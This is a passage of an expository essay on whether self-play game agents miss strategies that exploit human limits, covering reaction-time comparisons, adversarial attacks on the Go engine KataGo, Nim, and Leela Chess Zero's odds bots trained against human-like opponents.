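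The explanation remains tentative. The test used one map, one race and a simplified league without exploiters, and it stopped after a fixed amount of training. A faster agent might need longer to learn both skills and then overtake the slower one. The test opponents were AlphaStar agents, which can control their units far more precisely than most people. An agent that relied on unit control might therefore have done better against people than its rating suggests.

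OpenAI Five had reactions closer to a person's. It plays Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, and trained against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins for OpenAI Five. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

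The gap of 33 milliseconds probably understates the agent's speed advantage. The human figure is for a simple reaction, and people in the capture-the-flag study took more than twice as long to respond to a new opponent. OpenAI Five also received all the information available to its team at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues do not think this difference significantly biased the comparison with people. But it meant that no training opponent was ever looking at the wrong part of the map, so self-play could not reward an attack timed for such a moment.

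### When both sides move twice a second

A more recent agent plays a game whose rules remove much of a program's speed advantage. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, most of it hidden from view, and try to capture each other's general. Each turn lasts half a second and allows one move per player, so a program cannot act more often than a person. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained only against its current self, without human games, and with a reward based only on winning or losing. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

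The agent then spent two months on the public ladder. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated people, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

The agent usually chose its move in 32 milliseconds, so it was ready every turn, while a person who takes more than half a second to decide misses one. Its memory is probably a bigger advantage. For every square, its input records the last enemy army seen there and how long ago, along with the opponent's total army and territory over the last 512 turns. A person has to remember or guess all this. The copies it trained against received the same records, so the agent had no reason to learn to set traps for a forgetful opponent.

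Straka and colleagues did not separate speed from strategy, and they report no games with a slowed agent, longer turns or a reduced memory. But their results allow a rough check because the ladder includes bots, which do not tire or forget. If the agent's success depended on human limits, it should do worse against bots than against people of similar strength. It won 69 of 78 rated games against bots, or 88%. Three bots with peak ratings between 71 and 85 played most of those games. The agent won 88% of its games against people rated below 80 and 84% against people rated 80 to 89. This gives no sign that its success depended on human limits, although 78 games could not reveal a small effect, and the bots may have had weaknesses of their own.

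### Slowing the opponent instead

The experiments with delay slowed the agent. To find out whether an agent has learned to exploit slowness, researchers would have to slow its opponent. The usual test for a limit-dependent strategy uses a person with and without the limit as the opponent. Researchers could instead use the same kind of program with and without a human-like delay.

Any competent agent will do better against the delayed opponent, so the comparison needs a second agent that does not use the suspected tactic. Suppose the average scores are:

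| | Opponent without delay | Opponent with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the tactic | 0 | 0.3 |
| Agent with the tactic | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The agent without the tactic gains 0.3 just because its opponent has become slower. The tactic costs 0.2 against the fast opponent and adds 0.2 against the slow one, so it depends on the delay. If *a* is the agent with the tactic and *b* the one without it, the effect is

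[*u*(*a*, delayed) − *u*(*b*, delayed)] − [*u*(*a*, undelayed) − *u*(*b*, undelayed)],

which is 0.4 here. A skill that helps equally against both opponents, such as accurate dodging, gives zero. The games have to be close enough for the scores to move.

The delayed opponent also needs to have learned to cope with its delay. The fighting-game agent without prediction lost every game to Professor Pro, while a predicting agent with the same delay won some. Beating an agent that can't predict would show only that the delay had badly weakened it. Even a well-trained delayed program has only one human limit, so training against it could reveal tactics that exploit slow reactions but not those that depend on fatigue, forgetting or pressure from a chess clock.

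Because a tactic is often hard to remove from a neural network, researchers could instead train two otherwise identical agents, one against delayed copies of itself and one against undelayed copies, and test each against both kinds of opponent. If the first agent outperforms the second only against delayed opponents, it has learned to exploit slow reactions.

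## What do attacks on Go engines reveal about what self-play misses?

Attacks on Go engines show that self-play can miss even strategies that would beat the agent's own copies. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, became the strongest publicly available Go program and far surpassed the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games but lost to amateurs.

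### How KataGo learns

KataGo's neural network reads a board position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree. When KataGo is to move at position *x*, the walk continues to the next position *c* with the highest score on

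*V*(*c*) + α · π(*c*) · √(*S*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*)).

*V*(*c*) is the average value of the positions examined so far from *c* onward, π(*c*) is the policy's probability for the move that leads to *c*, and *S* is the number of positions examined from a given point onward. The second term is large for moves that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried, and α sets its weight. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, using the same network. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search adds it to the tree. After the search, KataGo favours the moves that were examined most.

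In self-play, KataGo chooses the moves for both sides this way. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's choices and the value to match the game's result. Because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone, the policy keeps getting a better target to imitate.

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest Go network of 2022. They estimate that training it took 57 million games and at least 15,881 GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on a V100 graphics processor. The network played like a weak professional without search and was stronger than any person with more than about 128 search visits per move.

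### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary through victim-play, in which it played against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues developed Adversarial MCTS, a version of Monte Carlo tree search that uses both the adversary's network and KataGo's. KataGo's ordinary search would have modeled KataGo as choosing moves the way the adversary does. In Adversarial MCTS, the search applies the formula above with the adversary's policy and value on the adversary's turns, and draws a move from KataGo's policy on KataGo's turns. The adversary can therefore plan to exploit a mistake that KataGo is likely to make, where an ordinary search would plan for a good reply. The method requires running KataGo's network on any position the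 search reaches, but not access to the network's weights.

The basic version treats KataGo as if it did not search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Against KataGo with eight visits, this raised one adversary's win rate from 15% to 88%.

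The adversary started from random weights. Wang and colleagues had ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also encouraged the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a better Go player. But a random player loses nearly every game to KataGo, so wins and losses alone gave it almost no information to learn from. The researchers therefore also trained the network to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost. They also used a curriculum that began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a later version once the adversary won more than half its games. After the adversary reached the strongest network, they gradually raised KataGo's search from none to 131,072 visits, requiring a 75% win rate before most increases.

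### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these matches skip that step, so a doomed stone left on the board can prevent the player around it from counting the area as territory. The adversary secured one corner and scattered weak stones through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on the count.

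This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Confusion between computer and human rules doesn't explain the losses, because KataGo received the computer rules as an input and had trained under them. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in standoffs that both sides should leave alone because whoever moves first loses stones. A different adversary learned to set up these positions.

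Training against KataGo with the new rule produced the cyclic attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the sequence. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole ring once no empty points remain next to it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

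The adversary trained against KataGo with the passing rule, but the attack worked just as well without it:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. Search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. More search did not help the adversary, which did best with 128 to 600 visits.

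Training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, won 94% of its games when KataGo used the passing rule and 4,096 visits.

Other engines have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves. After studying the adversary's games, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the attack against several more engines.

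### A loop instead of a ranking

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. No single rating can describe this loop, because the adversary would have to rank above KataGo and below amateurs. In Balduzzi and colleagues' terms, the adversary's advantage belongs to the cyclic part of Go.

The loop also shows that the adversary had found a specific weakness in KataGo instead of learning to play Go better. A stronger player could also have beaten KataGo, but it would have beaten amateurs too. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 97.3% win rate in an even game puts KataGo's exploitability at at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

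This is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top model of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rarer near the strongest play. Either the model fits Go less well than they thought, or KataGo is much further from the strongest play than we would expect from its superiority over people.

### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Each stopped the original adversary almost completely but failed against a newly trained one.

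KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence in December 2022. They started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. A later adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The developers then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which used a larger, more elongated ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

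They also found the gift attack, which does not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It would normally take one stone back at once, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was much less effective when KataGo searched further.

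*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the second defence, which repeated the cycle of attack and repair nine times. In each round, the researchers trained an adversary to beat the current KataGo, and then trained KataGo to withstand it by playing 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

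The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play to train a Go program built around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits, but a retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games when it used twice as many visits. Convolution is therefore not the only cause. Self-play is a likely one, but the cause could also be a more general feature of neural networks.

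In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggests that rings are too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn them well. They vary in size, in the empty space they enclose and in the status of the groups inside and outside them, which makes the number of combinations enormous. KataGo also fails to apply enough of what it learns from ordinary fights. Each adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws and gains nothing by finding the rest. The gift attack may have a similar cause. The rule against repetition almost never matters when this pattern of stones appears in ordinary games, and Wu found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions for the attack positions.

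In the repeated cycle, the attacks still took 18 times as much computing as the repairs. Tseng and colleagues suggest that attack methods that need less computing could supply enough variety to close the gap, or that training against a population of different strategies might find such attacks without a separate adversary.

### KataGo since 2024

These win rates describe networks from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has since changed. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the project has released a transformer design that misreads complicated fights less often. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a network that mixed convolution and transformer layers defended better against the cyclic adversary than a purely convolutional network did. Neither result shows whether an attacker could train a new adversary against these networks. Tseng and colleagues'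 transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but it lost most of its games to the retrained adversary even with far more search.

KataGo remains strong in ordinary play. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. Observers had expected him to lose even so. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. Pelrine, by contrast, gave an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and still beat it using the cyclic attack.

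### Blind spots in a solved game

Go is too complex for anyone to compute the best move in every position, so it is hard to say how widespread such blind spots are. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studies Nim, where a simple calculation shows who is winning. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The calculation is to write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play.

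Zhou and Riis trained agents to play Nim with a method modelled on AlphaZero, the self-play program whose approach KataGo follows. The value network correctly identified the winning side in 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with seven. The seven-heap policy was barely better than random at picking the best move. Even so, the agent's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, so this rating was a poor guide to how well the agent understood the game.

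They distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, because the players can then only remove single counters in turn. An agent that memorises this opening becomes a champion without learning to tell odd from even. But if it started mid-game, with the heap of two still there and an unknown number of single counters left, it would need to know whether that number was odd or even.

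Nim supports a narrower conclusion than Go does. Zhou and Riis mainly blame neural networks' difficulty with parity, or whether a number is odd or even. Changing one counter can reverse the answer, so seeing part of the position doesn't help, whereas seeing part of a Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. A different training method might therefore struggle with Nim too. However, they also found a related failure in chess, where the self-play engine Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves after searching more than a million positions. A conventional engine would usually find it almost instantly.

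### From machine victims to people

The Go attacks show another reason self-play can miss strategies. In the trap example, the trap loses 0.1 against a copy, so training makes it rarer. A cyclic attack would beat a copy of KataGo, so training would reward it if it ever succeeded. But both copies use the same value network. When that network rates the ring as safe, it also rates an attack on the ring as hopeless, so the attacking copy's search explores other moves.

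If self-play overlooked a strategy that would have won against copies of the agent, it is even less likely to develop one that depends on human limits and so only works against people. But the Go results don't show how many such strategies exist or how much an agent would gain from them.

The cyclic weakness also wasn't mainly a human-style limit on thinking. If a strategy depends on a limit, its advantage should disappear when the limit is removed. But the adversary still won most games when KataGo's search was increased about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million. Neither attack relied on KataGo being slow, distracted or forgetful, though the gift attack is closer to a limit-dependent strategy because further search prevents it more easily. Wu attributes this to the attack's length, since the mistake becomes visible within two or three moves.

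The attacks do not work against people. Amateurs beat both the pass adversary and the cyclic adversary, and Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against a cyclic attack. Victim-play finds the weaknesses of the victim it trains against, so training against a machine is a poor way to find human weaknesses. AlphaStar's exploiter agents had the same limitation.

The advantage of searching for a particular opponent's weaknesses does carry over to human opponents. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either attack. Their adversary found the cyclic attack after about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played against itself. An agent trained against people might likewise find strategies that much longer self-play had missed.

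That would be practical with a machine but not with a person, who would need 57 years without a break to play a million half-hour games. Adversarial MCTS also consults the victim's policy many times before each move, which nobody can do with a real person. An agent could search with a model of human play instead, but some of the weaknesses it found might not exist in people. The attack's win rate dropped from 97% against KataGo to 6.1% against Leela Zero, which shows how much less effective an attack can be when the real opponent differs from the one used in training.

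An agent could also learn from many people at once, for example through a popular online game. It would then mainly discover weaknesses that many of them share, such as slow reactions and limited memory. Separately trained Go engines similarly share the cyclic weakness.

People also adapt during an attack. The frozen KataGo repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, which gave the adversary time to perfect its method. A person who loses a ring of stones once is likely to watch for the trick next time, and can warn others. Tricks that depend on a human opponent's ignorance are therefore harder for an adversary to learn and stop working sooner.

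## What happens when a chess engine is trained against human-like opponents?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that learned by self-play, using AlphaZero's method. Since 2023 its developers have adapted it to give odds, which means starting a game without a knight, a rook or even the queen so that a weaker player has a chance. Each of their three main changes replaced part of what self-play had built into Leela with the assumption that its opponent is weaker or more human. Because people played Leela as these changes were made, the odds bots are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether self-play misses strategies that work on people. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports that the bots passed a million games on Lichess in December 2025. They run mostly on Kaufman's home computers.

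### Why a self-play engine gives odds badly

A side that starts a knight down should lose against perfect play. Leela's ordinary search, like KataGo's, gives more and more visits to the replies that turn out best for the opponent. As it continues, the value of every move approaches a certain loss, and the differences between moves shrink. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, writes that deeper search "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", so it picks the move that would last longest against a top engine such as Stockfish. But a person may find a long, simple win easier than a short, difficult one.

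In a lost position, a failed trap loses almost nothing, so the break-even rate from the earlier trap example falls close to zero. A trap can then be worth setting even if only one person in fifty would fall for it. A search that assumes perfect replies assigns no value to that chance.

Self-play also gives Leela little practice playing with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that regular networks played especially badly without a bishop. They seemed to play as if it were still on the board, and they neglected the pawn weaknesses its absence created. An odds bot can therefore improve by learning to play with fewer pieces, which helps against any opponent, or by learning what people tend to overlook. Self-play from odds positions could teach the first skill but not the second, because the bot's copy doesn't have human limits.

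### Contempt

The developers' first change, in July 2023, was a setting named contempt. Leela's network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, normally for two equally strong players. Contempt adjusts these chances for a difference in rating, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* reports that the first knight-odds bot used ratings of 3,300 for itself and 2,800 for its opponent. On the Elo scale, a player rated 500 points higher should score about 95% from an equal position.

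The contempt setting makes Leela rate positions more highly when a stronger player could still recover. It helped mainly by producing reasonable openings and avoiding forced exchanges. But it doesn't model which mistakes people make. The network's policy stays the same, and the search still finds refutations that a player rated 2,800 would miss.

### Practice against imitations of people

The second change was to train Leela's network on games against models of human players. The developers began with networks such as Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) describe in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Maia adapts Leela's type of network but was trained on human games from Lichess to predict the move a person would play, and it chooses moves without searching ahead. Each of the nine original versions was trained on players within a 100-point rating band and was best at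 predicting players near that band.

An ordinary engine that has been weakened may lose as often as a particular person, but it makes different mistakes. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far Stockfish could look ahead, its stronger versions still predicted human moves better at almost every level, including those of weak players. Leela matched human moves more often than these versions of Stockfish did, but about equally well for weak and strong players. An agent trained against a weakened engine could therefore learn to exploit errors that people rarely make.

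To generate training games, the developers had a Leela network start a piece down against a human-like network, with each always playing the same colour. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explained that this teaches a single network to play strongly for the side giving odds and like a human for the other. Leela's search uses the network on both players' turns, so after this training it predicts human-like replies and can search for moves that people are likely to miss.

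Training each odds network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games, about 1% or less of the 44 million that AlphaZero played against itself. However, Leela's developers started from a network that was already strong, and Kaufman estimates that starting from scratch would take millions of games.

Three matches at knight odds show how much the bot had improved by the end of 2024. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results against David Navara and Awonder Liang, two elite grandmasters with almost identical ratings. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the result of an unofficial match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, played with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move.

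| Opponent | Leela's network | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | Ordinary, with contempt | 2 | 2 | 6 | 30% |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Trained for odds | 14 | 2 | 2 | 83% |
| Liang, December 2024 | Trained for odds | 6 | 7 | 1 | 68% |

In the games with three minutes plus two seconds per move (3+2), Leela scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang. The best earlier result by any engine at Lenderman's time control was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters.

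The matches were short, and the opening book changed as well as the network. Kaufman maintains this book, a list of prepared first moves, and removes lines that do badly against people. These removals also adapt the bots to human opponents, without any training of the network.

### How search-contempt works

The third change, in February 2025, was a new search method. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes how it handles each position in the search:

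1. On Leela's own turns, the search chooses which moves to explore in the ordinary way.
2. On the opponent's turns, it does the same until it has visited the position a set number of times, *N*.
3. It then freezes the distribution, recording the number of visits *n*(*a*) that each reply *a* has received.
4. On every later visit, it picks the opponent's reply at random, choosing *a* with probability *n*(*a*)/*N*, however good or bad that reply has since turned out to be.

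Suppose *N* is 50, and the first 50 visits go to three replies: 30 to the first, 15 to the second and 5 to the third. Longer search then shows that Leela wins after the first two replies and loses after the third. Ordinary search would move nearly all further visits to the third reply, and the value of Leela's move would fall toward zero. Search-contempt keeps choosing the third reply one time in ten, so Leela's move keeps a value of about 0.9, where a win is 1 and a loss is 0. The search can also look much further for the best way to punish the other two replies.

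If *N* is unlimited, search-contempt is the same as ordinary search. Adversarial MCTS, the search used to attack KataGo, takes the opponent's replies from the victim's network, whereas search-contempt takes them from an early stage of Leela's own search. After the odds training, that early stage already favors moves that people play.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds:

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
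|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, the win rate peaked at 800 nodes and then fell, because the engine used the extra search to find replies that this opponent would not have played. With search-contempt, the win rate kept rising. The table shows that the method works against a weaker player, but this opponent was a fixed program that faced no time pressure or fatigue. Against people online, Joshi reports a gain of around 150 Elo points, which would raise an expected score of 50% to about 70%.

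Before search-contempt, the developers dealt with the problem by limiting Leela's search to around 800 nodes per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Kaufman chose the knight-odds limit by testing against networks that imitate grandmasters in fast games, where 15,000 nodes worked best. In January 2025 Leela played eight knight-odds games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. After Leela did poorly on the first day, Kaufman raised the limit to 30,000, reasoning that Benjamin would see more with so much time. Leela won the rest of the match by one game.

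Results against other strong players, mostly in faster games, improved after the same change. Kaufman could not explain why 30,000 nodes worked better against people when tests against imitations of human players had pointed to a lower number. The imitations were good enough to train on, but testing against them did not find the best setting for games against people.

With a low *N*, search-contempt can make Leela blunder by relying on mistakes that the opponent doesn't make. The developers later split the search between ordinary visits, which catch most such blunders, and visits that follow the frozen distribution. They also let Leela search more nodes once its position was no longer lost, at which point it can win by ordinary strong play.

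Joshi also used search-contempt in self-play from the normal starting position. With *N* set to 5, each copy treated the other as a player that examines each position only briefly. In one game, the objectively best move kept the game level, but the search chose a pawn advance that set a trap for its own copy and led to a lost position. On a scale from −1 to 1, the network initially evaluated that position at 0.004, while a long search put it at −0.82.

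Joshi suggests training networks through self-play that rewards traps and uses no human games, because these self-play games contain many positions that the network misjudges. Leela would learn to aim for positions that are misleading at first sight. People would fall for only some of them, because a neural network's initial evaluation of a position differs from a person's.

### Results against people since search-contempt

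In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the two highest-rated players in the world, played three matches against the odds bots. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he drew a match of one-minute games at queen odds, lost 14–2 at knight odds in fast games, and lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. He was surprised that the larger rook handicap did not help him more.

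*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a contest from March 2026, in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games against a bot that gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. At first, players had either three minutes for the whole game or two minutes plus one second per move. The bot scored over 86% in 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed three minutes plus one second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at that speed, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Felix Xie had the next best result, losing 25 to 32. The bot used a network trained for rook odds rather than for its own handicap.

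Leela's hardest test was a tournament with long games in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games at rook odds in which the human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela played quickly, handled up to 12 games at once on a single graphics processor, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, well above most club players, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela's performance rating was 2,321. Most of its wins came from very complicated positions in which the player eventually overlooked something.

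The players had to be extremely accurate to win. Lichess computes an accuracy score by comparing a player's moves with an engine's choices, and nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%. Some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Typically, Leela gradually reduced its handicap until one serious mistake by the player made the game close, and then won through the player's smaller mistakes.

### Avoiding exchanges and closing the position

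Most noticeably, the bots avoid exchanges. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a game in which Leela retreats a knight instead of trading it, even though this worsens its position. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish the move, but a person often fails to, because having more pieces on the board means there are more threats to check every turn.

Players disagree about whether avoiding trades exploits people in particular. One who commented on Nakamura's matches thought it works well against humans but probably not against engines. Kaufman replied that a side with less material should avoid even trades against anyone, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. A perfect opponent would win at either ratio, so the argument applies only to opponents who can miscalculate. Most programs can, though people are unusually prone to it.

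In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often closed the position by locking the pawns together so that pieces had few open lines. Its opponents then struggled to make progress without giving material back, and many failed to win endings where they were still about a piece ahead. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which gave opponents many chances to make a mistake in a three-minute game.

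Closed positions can also work against Leela. Pablo Restrepo, a player rated 2,082 on Lichess, drew several rook-odds games by locking the board and moving his king back and forth. Leela's developers say it often accepts a draw by repetition when it is still far behind. This fits its assumption that the opponent is strong enough for a draw to be a fair result. Stronger players refuse these draws and sometimes lose.

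Leela also plays unusual pawn structures, which take players out of positions they have studied, and it sets up stalemates in endings it would otherwise lose. One regular opponent, who has played about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot, kept falling for the stalemates at first but later learned to watch for them. Like the Stafford Gambit, these stalemate tricks stop working once the opponent knows the idea.

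### Strength, practice or the clock?

Greater strength at chess in general does not fully explain why the bots won. In ordinary chess, an engine usually improves when it searches more, but at queen odds, ordinary search did worse with 20,000 nodes than with 800. Search-contempt more than tripled the win rate at 20,000 nodes by changing what the search assumes about the opponent.

The gain from the odds networks is harder to interpret because part of it probably came from learning to play without a piece. Kaufman considers the bots far better than any normal engine at giving odds to programs trained on human games. They are probably also better at giving odds to traditional engines, but by a smaller margin. This suggests a mixture of general skill and exploitation. A cleaner test would be to train a second network by self-play from the same odds positions, then compare how much each network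 gains against people and against engines.

Kaufman also sees little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2,500 and giving them to a human-like program of equal strength. What Leela learns from playing such programs therefore seems to work against people too, at least well enough to win.

Inexperience explains some of the losses. Games without a knight leave familiar opening theory early, and Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds bot beforehand helped win the prize. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess player describes beating the knight-odds bot with a 250-year-old opening line. But practice was not enough for Benjamin, who had played hundreds of games against the odds bots before the January 2025 match. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman (2024) reports that Benjamin had lost 62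 games, drawn 14 and won one at knight odds with ten minutes plus three seconds per move, and blames time pressure for many of the losses.

Time pressure is the most serious alternative explanation for the bots' results. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that very fast games prove little because people overlook simple things in them, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that the bots would perform several hundred points worse at slow speeds, but pointed out that cheating is harder to detect in long online games. Even one extra second per move seemed to matter in the prize contest. The bot performed more than 100 points better at the faster time controls, although most of the slower games came later, when players had more experience.

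More time helps people in any kind of chess, but the Jerusalem report allows a rough estimate of whether it helps them more against the odds bots than against other opponents. Against players in the world's top 50, mostly at 3+2, the rook-odds bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance was 2,909, which is 588 points above its 2,321 in the slower Jerusalem games. In ordinary chess, the usual estimate of the improvement between these speeds is about 500 points. The remaining 90 or so would come from the bots' style of play. But with so few games, the 588 has a standard error of about 70 points, and the two groups of players were very different, so the extra benefit could easily be zero.

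The bots also can't choose to set traps when a player is short of time, because, as Kaufman notes, Leela doesn't receive the opponent's remaining time as an input. The player with 1,400 games remarked on its "uncanny ability" to make fast moves that need accurate answers when only seconds remain. This happens because Leela plays quickly and complicates the position throughout the game. Training against networks like Maia can teach Leela which moves people overlook. Because Maia doesn't get tired, that training can't also teach Leela to wait until people are exhausted.

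The Jerusalem games show that Leela can win at rook odds without a fast clock, but also that its advantage has limits. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in long games, an evenly matched opponent at rook odds would be rated about 2,400, far below the grandmasters the same bot beats in fast games. Most of the bots' famous results therefore depend on both difficult positions and little time to solve them.

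### Equal positions with unequal results

Odds games start from badly unbalanced positions. In ordinary chess, information about how people play could still help an engine if some positions it rates as equal were easier for people to play from one side. Park (2026) tested this in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* with 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality. People reached these positions about 16 million times on Lichess in October 2025.

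Park used the players' ratings to predict the result of each game, then measured how far the actual result differed from the prediction. The average difference for a position is its skew. A skew of 0.02 means White scored two percentage points more than expected. To check that the skews were not noise, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups, kept only games between members of the same group, and tested whether a position's skew in one group predicted its skew in the other.

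The skew carried over. Comparing positions only with others from the same opening family, Park found a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean that the skew carried over in full and 0 that it did not carry over. Random measurement error lowers such a slope, and correcting for it brought the slope close to 1. The October skews also predicted those of June 2026, with a slope of 0.90.

Most skews are small, with a median size of about 0.018. In 71 positions, the skew is at least 0.05 in the same direction in both groups, roughly equivalent to a 50-point rating advantage. Some of these positions come from sharp gambits, but others are quiet, with no apparent tactics.

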